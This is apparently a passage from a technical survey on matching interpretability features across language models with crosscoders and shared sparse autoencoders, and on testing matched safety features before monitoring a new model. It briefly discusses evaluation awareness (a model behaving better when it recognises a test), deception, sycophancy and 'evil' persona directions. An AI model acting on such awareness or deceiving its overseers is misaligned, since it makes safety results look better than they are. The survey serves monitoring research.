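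The opposite error, false exclusivity, also appeared. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to belong to one model, but only 305 of them still did with 100,000 tokens. The researchers took 66 of the most suspicious features and measured the encoders' raw responses without any selection. Only 24 responded in one model alone, 21 of them in Gemma. Because the method discourages exclusive features, 24 out of 32,768 does not estimate how much these models differ.

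### A feature can write to every layer and read from one

A standard crosscoder can produce false sharing without any selection rule. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, studied crosscoders trained on eight layers of a single model. They compared two numbers for each feature, both of which run from 1 (one layer) to 8 (all layers equally):

- The first adds up the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors and divides by the longest.
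- The second hides one layer at a time from the encoder, measures how much the feature's strength changes, adds up the changes and divides by the largest.

In a crosscoder for the small model Pythia-410M, features belonged to more than 7 layers on average when measured by decoder length, which is nearly all of them, but their strength depended on only about 2. Features that depended on one layer tended to detect surface patterns, such as digits or closing brackets. Those that depended on many layers more often detected words related in meaning, such as US states or verbs of advocacy.

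The same thing could happen between two models. A feature's encoder could read only model A's activations, while its decoder adds vectors of equal length to both models' reconstructions. Its relative decoder norm would be 0.5, so it would count as shared. But the decoder vector for model B might only capture how B's activations usually shift on texts where model A has the concept. Hiding each model's activations from the encoder in turn would show whether the feature depends on both.

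A low second number doesn't prove that the other layers lack the concept. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so an encoder that can read a concept from one layer gains little from reading it from seven others. A separate classifier for each layer would be a better test, as it would be for Llama and Qwen.

Demou and colleagues tied the weights of the crosscoder's different layers together and hid each layer from the encoder at random 5% of the time. Together, these changes roughly doubled the second number, while tying the weights alone did not raise it. Randomly hiding layers is similar to SharedSAE's selection by one random model, since in both cases a feature has to work when some of the usual inputs are missing. On Gemma 2 2B, however, single features were better at recognizing known categories, such as news topics, with weight tying alone than with both changes.

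### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

The older alternative trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, then pairs the features whose activations correlate best on the same text. It also needs aligned tokens, but its training doesn't encourage the autoencoders to learn matching features.

*SharedSAE* tested this method leniently, letting each feature take its best partner in the other dictionary even if another feature had already taken it. Only 35% of the features had a correlation above 0.5, compared with 86% in the shared dictionary when features were selected using each model alone.

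Much of the failure has nothing to do with differences between the models. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model, Qwen3, with different random seeds, the median best correlation was 0.77. There are at least two reasons why independent dictionaries disagree:

- **Different concepts.** A model probably represents far more concepts than a dictionary has entries, and two dictionaries can cover different ones. A concept that one of them leaves out has no partner to match.
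- **Different splits.** One dictionary may have a single feature for cities, while the other has one for European cities and another for American ones. If a rare feature splits into $n$ equal parts that never fire together, its correlation with any one part is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two parts give 0.71 and four give 0.5, although both dictionaries cover the concept completely.

Real differences between models add to this mismatch. Thasarathan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between their universal dictionary and separate autoencoders for the same vision models. They paired the decoder vectors one to one and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 23% of the universal features matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. They suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training misses. But they compared these figures only with random vectors.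 A second ordinary autoencoder with a different seed would have shown how much mismatch to expect from a change of seed alone.

Matching features between separately trained dictionaries misses most features, but a strong match is better evidence than an equally strong one in a shared dictionary, because no training objective pushed the features to agree. A team could use a shared dictionary to find candidate pairs, then look for the most important ones in separately trained dictionaries. A strong match there would make false sharing much less likely, though failing to find one would mean little.

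### Whether descriptions carry over

With a shared dictionary, someone could describe a feature once and reuse the description for every model. The SharedSAE paper tested this by having a language model write descriptions for 100 features and scoring each description in each of the four models.

When a description scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one model, it averaged 0.85 across all four. That average includes the model where the description passed, so the average for the other three is somewhat lower. Only about 17% of the tested cases reached the 0.9 threshold. Dedicated autoencoders also had few clear descriptions, so the problem seems to be automatic labelling more than sharing a dictionary.

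In a second test, the researchers labelled 90 features separately for each model, without seeing the other models' labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 features. This is a strong result, but the researchers had chosen the features partly because their strengths already correlated well across models. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse, and the rest concerned words, phrases and grammar.

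They also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier studies had reported, and required each feature to respond in all four models. They report that six features passed, including ones for positive appraisal, hedged claims and programming operations. The searches for moral wrongdoing and for distress led to the same feature, which fires on negative language in general, so the study did not find a shared feature specific to wrongdoing.

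Even a good description of a feature doesn't show that the models use it in the same way. For each of 280 features, the researchers added its direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose probability score rose most. Two models' lists typically overlapped by 0.19, where 1 would mean identical lists, compared with 0 for mismatched features. Differences in language and spelling lower the figure. For example, one feature promoted English geological terms in Gemma and Chinese ones in Qwen. Even allowing for this, the effects are related but far from identical. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution. Across 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems, the models' representations were most similar on the problems where their reasoning failed.

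### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

Adding a new model to a crosscoder requires retraining it from scratch, after which the old feature numbers and descriptions no longer apply. SharedSAE can add the model while keeping everything learned for the original models fixed. The new model gets its own encoder and decoder, which train on the same text as before. Half of the training steps use the active features selected jointly by the original models, and the other half use those selected by the new model alone.

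The researchers first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then added the missing one. When the added model selected its own features, they explained about 98% as much variance as its dedicated autoencoder did. Its feature strengths correlated with those of the original models as well as if it had been included from the start. Each run took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU.

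They then added three models that the dictionary had never included:

| Added model | Share of its dedicated SAE's variance explained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most layers | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from Tencent | 101% |

After training only on the original models' selections, Qwen3.5 reached 43% when selecting alone. Mapping Qwen3.5's activations linearly into Qwen3's and using Qwen3's encoder takes less compute and reached 67%.

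These scores measure how well the old features rebuild the new model's activations on educational web pages, not on conversations. A chat model may behave much like its base model on such text, while its refusals and other trained behaviour appear mainly in chats, so the result for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct doesn't show that the dictionary can represent what chat training added.

A frozen dictionary also has no entries for concepts found only in the new model. Training can leave such a concept out, or represent it with existing features whose descriptions fit it badly. If a new model had learned to recognize when someone is testing it, a reviewer might see only an old feature for exams activate. The method suits a team that wants to track known features in a new model, but looking for new features would still require a crosscoder with reserved entries or another way to compare the models.

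## Matching features across model sizes and training checkpoints

When a team wants to find a known feature in a new model, the new model is usually larger than the old one or is the same model after more training. In either case, the less capable model may lack the concept, or may have one direction for it where the other model has several. Directions can also rotate during training.

### Three sizes in one crosscoder

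In an early experiment in the note that introduced crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. They don't say how large the models were. Each feature had a decoder vector for every layer of every model.

This gives 30 decoder lengths per feature. To summarize them across the whole dictionary, they used nonnegative matrix factorization, a form of factor analysis. If $\mathbf{n}_i$ is the list of 30 lengths for feature $i$, the method looks for a few profiles $\mathbf{p}_k$, each also a list of 30 numbers, such that

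$$\mathbf{n}_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4} h_{ik}\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

The weight $h_{ik}$ measures how closely feature $i$ follows profile $k$. None of the numbers can be negative, so profiles cannot cancel each other, and each one picks out a group of layers that tend to share features.

With four profiles, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow.

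That explains only one of the two middle profiles. If the larger models had only added concepts, the smallest model's middle-layer features would also have long decoder vectors in the larger models, and all three models would share a profile. Since the smallest model has its own profile, many of its middle-layer features must be weak or missing in the larger models. The larger models may represent those concepts differently, or the crosscoder may have failed to match them.

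The experiment can't separate these explanations. The crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which can create false exclusive features, and the researchers chose the number of profiles, so a run with three profiles might have merged the two middle groups. They called the analysis very preliminary and planned to look at the features responsible, but no follow-up seems to have appeared.

### One direction in the small model, several in the large one

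A simple example shows how size can break one-to-one matching. Suppose a small model represents dishonesty along a single direction, while a large model has separate directions for lying, fraud and bluffing. All the directions have length 1, the three in the large model are at right angles, and each text contains one of the three kinds, equally often. A crosscoder could represent this in at least three ways:

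| Arrangement | Dictionary entries | Active per text | L1 penalty per text | Share of the concept explained in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged feature | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 33% |
| Three shared features | 3 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| One feature exclusive to the small model, three to the large one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The merged feature has only one decoder vector in the large model, and the best choice is the average of the three directions. This vector has length $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, and accounts for a third of the squared length on each text. With $n$ finer concepts, the share would be $1/n$. The feature would still count as shared by relative decoder norm, which would be about 0.63 for the small model under the sum formula.

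The three shared features have different directions in the large model but the same direction in the small one. This describes both models accurately but takes three dictionary entries, and if the dictionary is nearly full, two of those may be more useful for other features. For a rare concept, training would probably produce the merged feature instead. A reviewer would see that feature correctly labeled "shared" and might not notice that the large model distinguishes fraud from bluffing.

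Matching is harder if the models divide a concept differently. Suppose the small model has four directions for dishonesty, one for each topic (money, health, politics and relationships), and the large model has five, one for each kind of dishonesty. Shared features would need a dictionary entry for each of the 20 combinations, while exclusive features would need only 4 + 5 = 9. Training with BatchTopK would tend to produce the shared features. The L1 penalty is the same either way, as in Latent Decoupling, so a crosscoder trained with it and short of dictionary entries would save 11 by learning only exclusive features, although both models represent dishonesty. If this happened often in the three-size crosscoder, it could have produced the separate profile for the smallest model.

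Researchers could look for one-to-many matches by searching for groups of features whose decoder vectors are nearly parallel in the small model and spread out in the large one. No published comparison of model sizes seems to have done this.

### Carrying features up with a linear map

Chen and colleagues also used their linear maps, which the exclusivity score relies on, to study the effect of model size within a family. Their pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Mapping from the smaller model to the larger worked less well than the reverse. It gave a next-token loss 11–39% higher than the larger model's own, with the Gemma pair described earlier at the top of that range. Mapping from larger to smaller gave a loss 8–17% higher than the smaller model's own.

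If a small model has width 2,000 and a large one 4,000, a linear map can send the small model's directions to at most a 2,000-dimensional subspace of the large model's space. Features mapped this way cannot point outside that subspace, where the large model may have concepts of its own. Chen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation of why a sparse autoencoder transferred to the larger model did clearly worse than one trained there. Continuing to train the transferred autoencoder still took 30–50% less compute than training one from scratch.

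They also asked which features transfer. A language model wrote versions of each sentence in a set, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it fired on every version and as semantic otherwise. Then they measured how well each feature's estimated effect on the next token correlated between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

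Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings and keep a similar core for the structure of language. This fits the dishonesty example, but how often a feature fires could also explain some of the pattern. A feature that fires on almost any sentence would fire on every version and count as structural, and the map would fit it better because it occurs often in the training text. The language steering vectors described earlier also transferred better for more common languages.

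A few features kept their known functions after the transfer. In GPT-2 small, one feature increases the attention that a later part of the model pays to the first token. It did the same in GPT-2 medium but also had the opposite effect there, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious.

For monitoring, mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space may be the better choice. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Pythia 70M's activations and applied them to Pythia 160M's activations mapped in this way. The classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on the larger model. A team could in principle keep its old detector and map a new model's activations into the old model's space, though the detector could detect only distinctions that the old model represented.

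Starting from sparse features may also help when mapping from a smaller model to a larger one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B with vectors mapped from smaller models, and steering worked better when the map started from a sparse autoencoder's feature strengths than from the small model's activations. A dictionary usually has many more features than the model has dimensions, so a map from feature strengths can in principle reach the larger model's whole activation space.

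### Reading emergence from decoder lengths

Training checkpoints are easier to compare than models of different sizes because the checkpoints have the same width, tokenizer and architecture. Researchers don't need to align text between checkpoints, and they can compare directions to some extent.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and separately on 32 of Pythia-6.9B. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, and 20 of the 32 used came from before step 10,000, when change is fastest. Each feature has a decoder vector for every checkpoint, and training keeps that vector short at checkpoints where the model lacks the feature. A feature's 32 decoder lengths therefore show when it appears, peaks and fades.

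To check whether decoder length reflects how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, they trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the feature fires. If it does, the classifier should make more errors where the decoder vector is short. The correlation between error and length averaged −0.87, so the prediction held, at least in the smallest dictionary, which had 6,144 features. Comparisons of unrelated models lack this kind of test.

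Most features followed one of two patterns:

- **Initialization features** were present in the untrained network. They dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded.
- **Emergent features** began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Most of them lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

An untrained network already has features of the first kind, so a long decoder vector doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a concept.

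Most features' decoder vectors also changed direction around step 1,000. The vectors before and after that point were nearly at right angles, and they rotated more slowly afterwards. For these features, a direction taken from step 500 would therefore not work at the end of training, while one taken from step 5,000 might still partly work. A crosscoder can match features across this change because it matches them by when they fire.

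More complex features tended to appear later in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly emerged between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly sampled features in Pythia-160M, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each feature's peak, so they accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

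A dictionary can also split one concept into several features that cover different periods of training. In their largest dictionary, with 98,304 features, Ge and colleagues found three features that all fire on long passages with repeated text. Each covered a different stretch of training, with abrupt switches between them. Almost exactly one of the three was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, which suggests that the model kept the concept throughout, although the decoder lengths alone would imply that it twice lost one concept and gained another. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often, and they suspect that the concept's firing pattern shifted slightly during training.

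The related features were found by searching for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 at any pair of checkpoints. This search relies on the checkpoints sharing coordinates, so it wouldn't work between models of different sizes, where the same error would be harder to notice.

### Relative Indirect Effects

Decoder lengths measure how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, but the model may not use that feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) introduced the Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) to measure how much a model uses a feature, and applied it to subject-verb agreement.

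They work with sentence openings such as "The octopi", where "have" is the right continuation and "has" is wrong. For each opening $x$, the model's error score is

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the amount by which this score rises when its strength is set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. For an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B, the measure is

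$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^B|}{|\text{IE}_i^A| + |\text{IE}_i^B|}$$

RelIE uses the same formula as the relative decoder norm, but with the effects of removing a feature in place of the lengths of its decoder vectors. If removing a feature raises the score by 0.6 at the earlier checkpoint and by 0.2 at the later one, its RelIE is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, so it mattered mainly at the earlier checkpoint. Removing thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients.

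Researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models of about a billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply. In Pythia, for example, accuracy rose from about chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

To compare the two measures, they took the ten most important features for each task, removed each one for real at both checkpoints, and compared the sizes of the effects. The table shows how well each measure predicted the ranking, where 1 is perfect:

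| Training tokens at the two checkpoints | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128 million and 1 billion | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Pythia, 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pythia, 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| OLMo, 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| OLMo, 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OLMo, 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.80 | 0.93 |

RelIE has a built-in advantage because it estimates the same effect that the test measures, so the column for the relative decoder norm is more informative. The relative norm predicts fairly well which checkpoint relies on a feature more, but it predicts this less well when one checkpoint has had about 70 to 90 times as much training as the other, or when one is barely trained.

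A low RelIE doesn't show that a checkpoint lacks a feature, though. One Pythia feature, for the word "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model probably relied on other features for agreement at 4 billion tokens, rather than forgetting the word and then learning it again. The measure also ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5, as if it had the same role in both.

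In Pythia and OLMo, the features that mattered early in training mostly detected particular words or word endings, such as "-ists". Later ones covered broader grammatical classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for groups of people, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, some features for a single language were replaced by features that fire across several. By the last checkpoint, languages written in Latin script shared more of their most important features for number agreement than Hindi and Arabic did.

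In the dishonesty example, the more capable model makes finer distinctions, but the BLOOM result shows that more training can also merge concepts. One feature in the later model may therefore correspond to several in the earlier one, and a method that looks only for splits would miss these merges.

The crosscoders also reconstructed the most trained checkpoints least well. In the Pythia triplet, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.03 in the earliest checkpoint, 0.16 in the middle one and 0.54 in the latest. Bayazit and colleagues point out that the early checkpoints already predict badly, so their loss has less room to rise. Even so, the dictionary missed the most of what the model uses in the latest checkpoint, and the newest model is the one a safety team most needs to understand.

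### The largest size gap so far

Among joint dictionaries with stated model sizes, the widest gap seems to be in the distillation study described earlier, where the teacher has 7 billion parameters, about five times as many as the 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same family. The models in *SharedSAE* all have between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each of their two model sizes, so they did not match features across sizes.

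Single directions have transferred across much larger differences in model size. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a steering direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model recheck its reasoning less. He fitted linear maps to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters, with about 22 billion active for any one token. That is about 140 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B in total, or 13 times as many active ones. After he tuned the steering strength for each model, the direction shortened answers by 30–35% on 400 mathematics questions at all four sizes tested. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3–7 percentage points at every size.

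This shows that a direction for a broad habit can remain usable across models of very different sizes, at least within one family. It is weaker evidence about specific concepts, which transferred least reliably in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, and one working direction doesn't show whether thousands of features would match. Training a crosscoder jointly on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, which differ in size by a factor of about 43, would test that. Both models are public and share a tokenizer, which would avoid most of the alignment problems between unrelated models.

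## Testing matched pairs of safety-relevant features

Suppose a joint dictionary has an entry labelled "deception", with one direction in an old model and another in a new one. Before a team uses the new direction as a warning sign, it needs evidence that the two directions do the same job, and the decoder lengths can't provide that. The pair should pass five tests:

- The feature fires on the same new text in both models.
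- One description predicts when it fires in both.
- Steering has the same effect in both.
- The feature goes with the same behaviour in both.
- The pair returns when researchers retrain the dictionary.

### The same text

To test this, researchers encode each model's activations separately, using text that the dictionary wasn't trained on. They can then count how many of a feature's 50 strongest positions are the same in both models. *SharedSAE* did better on this measure than separate dictionaries paired afterwards. The median correlation between feature strengths in the two models was 0.72 on Wikipedia pages, a source not used in training, compared with 0.785 on the usual educational web pages.

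If a pair passes, both directions detect something that occurs in the same places. If it fails, the dictionary may have paired the wrong directions, or the new model may use the concept on different text. The selection step may also have dropped a weak but real response, which researchers can check by reading the encoder's raw scores. In *SharedSAE*, these scores showed that the best-responding other model reacted at a median of 100% of the strongest positions for features that all four models use, compared with 0% for the few features that belonged to one model.

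For a safety feature, the choice of test text matters at least as much as the amount. Educational web pages contain few refusals, and a "deception" feature that researchers test only on crime stories might only detect crime stories. The test set should include near misses, such as honest mistakes, jokes and fiction in the case of deception.

### The same description

A reviewer writes a description from the examples where the feature fires most strongly in the old model, and a judge uses it to predict where the feature fires in the new model. If the predictions are accurate, the old notes about the feature still apply. If they aren't, the description may have been poor from the start, so the reviewer should first check that it predicts the old model's feature on text not used to write it. *SharedSAE* wrote its descriptions from one million positions and scored them on a separate 200,000.

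A feature description can transfer well between models and still be wrong in all of them. *SharedSAE* found the same general feature for negative language in both its wrongdoing and distress searches. A team that had run only the wrongdoing search might have called it a wrongdoing feature in all four models. To avoid this mistake, the test needs negative texts that involve no wrongdoing, such as a report on an earthquake.

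A shared response to a broad category such as "harmful content" is also weak evidence that two features match. For ten categories of content, *SharedSAE* took each model's five most selective features and measured how well their counterparts in the other models picked out the same category. Features in the shared dictionary kept all of their precision. Features from separately trained dictionaries kept 97%, although most of those pairs agree poorly on individual tokens.

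### The same effect

Steering tests whether a direction changes what a model writes. *SharedSAE* took 12 features with descriptions, ten of them for high-level concepts, and added each one's direction to all four models while they continued 16 prompts. A steering strength of 1 meant the level the feature reaches on its strongest natural examples in that model. Language-model judges, who didn't know which texts came from steered models, rated whether the concept appeared and how coherent the text was:

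| Steering strength | Rise in how often the concept appeared | Coherence, steered | Coherence, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16–0.22 | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 | 0.30–0.42 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 | about 0.5 | text breaks down | 3.8–4.3 |

The coherence ratings leave out Gemma, whose text scored poorly even without steering. The unsteered scores differ between strengths because the researchers sampled text differently at strength 1 than at strengths 2 and 4. Adding a random feature's direction, scaled to the same length, changed how often the concept appeared by at most 0.04, so the effect came from the particular directions and not from their length.

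Results for individual features varied more than these averages suggest. At strength 2, a feature for geological layers and one for text in capitals worked in all four models, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in only three. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never worked. Across a wider set of features, a feature's description was much more likely to carry over between models than its effect. Scores for the clarity of the description correlated at 0.93 between models, while scores for whether intervening on the feature produced the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37.

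If a pair steers both models the same way, both can use the direction to produce the behaviour. If it steers neither, it may still be good at detecting the topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features for the Falun Gong movement in Qwen and for Native American conflicts in Llama that fired on clear topics but had no consistent steering effect. They suspect that such features are narrower parts or correlates of the features that control behaviour. If a pair steers only one model, the two models probably use the direction differently, provided the steering was equally strong in both.

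Testing a refusal feature requires two sets of prompts. For the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 30 requests for protected text to see whether suppressing the feature stopped the refusals, and 30 harmless questions to see whether amplifying it caused new ones. They also rated coherence, because a model that produces incoherent text also stops refusing. Testing a matched pair would mean running both sets on both models.

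### The same behaviour

Steering shows how a direction can affect a model's behavior when researchers amplify or suppress it, but a team that monitors a model needs to know what the feature means when nobody intervenes. Suppose a feature labelled "refusal" fires on the same 100 harmful requests in both models. The old model refuses 95 of them and the new model refuses 40. The feature passes the test on the same text, and the description "harmful requests" predicts when it fires in both models. But a monitor that treats it as a sign of refusal would be wrong on 60 of the 100 requests in the new model.

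Researchers can test a matched refusal feature by comparing, separately for each model, its strength on requests the model refuses with its strength on requests the model answers. Deception is harder to test this way because it requires known cases of the model itself deceiving someone, not just text about deception. One option is to use models deliberately trained to deceive, though a feature may behave differently in a model that learned deception some other way.

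Two models can behave alike without having matching features, as Llama and Qwen may do when they refuse similar requests. So failing to find a counterpart to the old model's refusal feature doesn't show that the new model refuses less.

### The same pair after retraining

Changing only the random seed can change the features a dictionary learns, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *SharedSAE* cites this finding as evidence that separately trained dictionaries disagree on most features. In its own comparison of two Qwen3 dictionaries, described earlier, counting only features that were each other's best match raised the median correlation from 0.77 to 0.87. Many features therefore recur across dictionaries, but a researcher with only one dictionary can't tell which ones.

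Overall quality scores show that the method is stable, but not whether retraining recovers the same features. Three versions of the shared dictionary trained with different seeds explained the same share of the variance to within 0.003. The typical agreement between models also barely changed when the researchers retrained the dictionary on three of the four models.

Researchers can test a matched pair by comparing two crosscoders trained on the same two models. Suppose a feature in the first crosscoder has the directions $\mathbf{d}^A$ in Llama and $\mathbf{d}^B$ in Qwen. They find the feature in the second crosscoder whose Llama direction is closest to $\mathbf{d}^A$, then measure the cosine similarity between its Qwen direction and $\mathbf{d}^B$. Both comparisons are within one model, because cosine similarity between a Llama direction and a Qwen direction is uninformative. If the second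 crosscoder pairs nearly the same Llama direction with a different Qwen direction, the Llama feature may be real, but its match in Qwen was an accident.

A matched pair that reappears when the crosscoder is retrained can still be wrong because of the training data. If two different concepts always occur together in the training text, every retrained crosscoder will probably pair them.

### Why counts of safety features mislead

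Jiralerspong and Bricken sorted by topic the possibly harmful features that Claude had flagged in Llama and Qwen. Llama had 141 features for sexual content and Qwen had 46, while each had 7 for psychological manipulation. These counts don't show that Llama has three times as many concepts related to sexual content, because training with another seed could split the same material into a different number of features or cover different parts of it.

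A better count uses several runs. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if one run finds $n_1$ safety concepts, another finds $n_2$, and they have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If each run finds 40 concepts and 20 of them are the same, the second run found half of the first run's list, so it probably found about half of all the concepts. The estimated total is 80. The estimate assumes that every concept is equally easy to find. Common concepts tend to turn up in both runs, which increases the overlap $m$, so the estimate will usually be too low.

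Three Llama and Qwen crosscoders that differed only in their seed found 6, 3 and 3 China-related features in Qwen, seven different ones in total. The formula estimates a total of 9, 6 or 9, depending on the pair of runs. These counts are too small to show whether any features are still missing, but they vary enough between runs that we can learn little about a model from a single run's count.

### Translating a personality trait from Llama to Qwen

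Jiralerspong and Bricken came close to a pairing test on safety-relevant behaviour when they checked whether their crosscoder had aligned Llama and Qwen correctly. They first found directions in Llama for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour, using the method from *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), which works on activations without a dictionary. They then translated each direction into Qwen through the crosscoder's shared features.

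Let $\mathbf{v}^A$ be the direction in Llama. The method finds the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with $\mathbf{v}^A$, and uses those similarities as weights:

$$w_i = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^A, \mathbf{v}^A\right) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{v}^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^B$ is a weighted average of the same ten features' decoder vectors in Qwen. The last step rescales it to the length of $\mathbf{v}^A$.

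No single feature matched any of the traits closely, as the table shows:

| Trait | Highest similarity to a feature | What the closest features fire on | Llama when steered | Qwen when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture and sadism, manipulation, attempts to bypass safety measures | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language, exaggerated or ironic claims | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |
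| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal writing, corporate and legal language, numbered lists | Made-up Nobel Prize winners | Made-up Nobel Prize winners |

These similarities are low but well above chance. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.07 with the closest of 131,072 other random directions. The ten features together also cover much more of each trait's direction than any one of them does. If they were at right angles to one another, the share they cover would be the sum of their squared similarities, or about 73% for evil, 62% for sycophantic and 54% for hallucinating. The real shares are probably lower because features on related topics tend to overlap.

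The result is good evidence that many of the shared features are correctly paired. If the Qwen directions were unrelated to the Llama ones, their average would be an arbitrary direction, which would be unlikely to make Qwen flatter people.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about any single pair. Suppose the ten features have equal weights and perpendicular directions of equal length, and three of them are matched to the wrong features in Qwen. The translated vector would still have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the correct one, and steering would probably still work. The experiment therefore shows that a mixture of ten features has a similar effect in both models, but not that Qwen has a sycophancy feature that matches one in Llama.

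Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't quantify the transfer. The complete results in the paper's appendix are sample replies from both models, with and without steering. They have no ratings and no comparison with a control direction, although the paper does rate the effects of the political features on 30 prompts each. Two controls would help:

- **Random features:** Steer Qwen with the average of ten random shared features, at the same length. This would show how much of the change any strong push would cause.
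- **Swapped traits:** Rate the replies that the "evil" direction produces for hallucination, and the other way round. This would show whether each direction is specific to its trait. A feature for dramatic, introspective prose is among the ten closest for both traits, so they may be partly mixed.

These controls matter most for the hallucinating trait because few of its closest features relate to making things up. Pushing a model towards formal text and numbered lists could be enough to make it answer confidently with a list of invented names. The models' replies would then match even though the models didn't share a representation of hallucinating.

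### Evaluation awareness in a system card

Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports how Anthropic tested the model, as a case where the company used model diffing on evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to treat its situation as a test. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make the safety results look too good.

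Stages of one model's training are easier to compare than unrelated models, but matched features still need to be tested on behaviour. If a feature for "this looks like a test" fires more often late in training, the model may have become more likely to classify text as a test, or the feature may now also respond to other artificial-looking text, such as homework problems. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the feature on two fixed sets of text, one of real tests and one of ordinary requests that look artificial.

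### What a valid pair lets researchers compare

Once a pair passes these tests, researchers can ask whether both models have the feature, how strongly it affects each model, and how often it fires.

**Presence** is the easiest property to compare. A pair that passes shows that both models have the feature at the layers the dictionary reads. But if no pair passes, the new model may still have the concept, because the dictionary may not have learned an entry for it in this training run.

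**Effect** means how much steering changes the behaviour. Comparing effects between two models assumes that the steering is equally strong in both, which isn't true of vectors of the same length if one model's activations are longer. Researchers can instead scale the steering to each feature's natural range, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do by setting a strength of 1 to the highest level the feature reached in the training data. Even then, a model with a larger effect isn't necessarily more prone to the behaviour, because it may respond strongly to a direction that it seldom uses.

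**Firing rate** is what a monitoring team would most like to compare, and it needs the most assumptions. A high correlation between two models' feature strengths isn't enough, because it stays the same if one model's strengths are all half as large. A fixed threshold could then miss most of that model's cases. The team therefore has to measure, for each model, how often the feature fires on known cases of the behaviour and how often it fires by mistake. If the feature detects a share $r$ of real cases and fires on a share $f$ of other replies, and the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of all replies, then the overall firing rate $q$ is

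$$q = rp + f(1-p) \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

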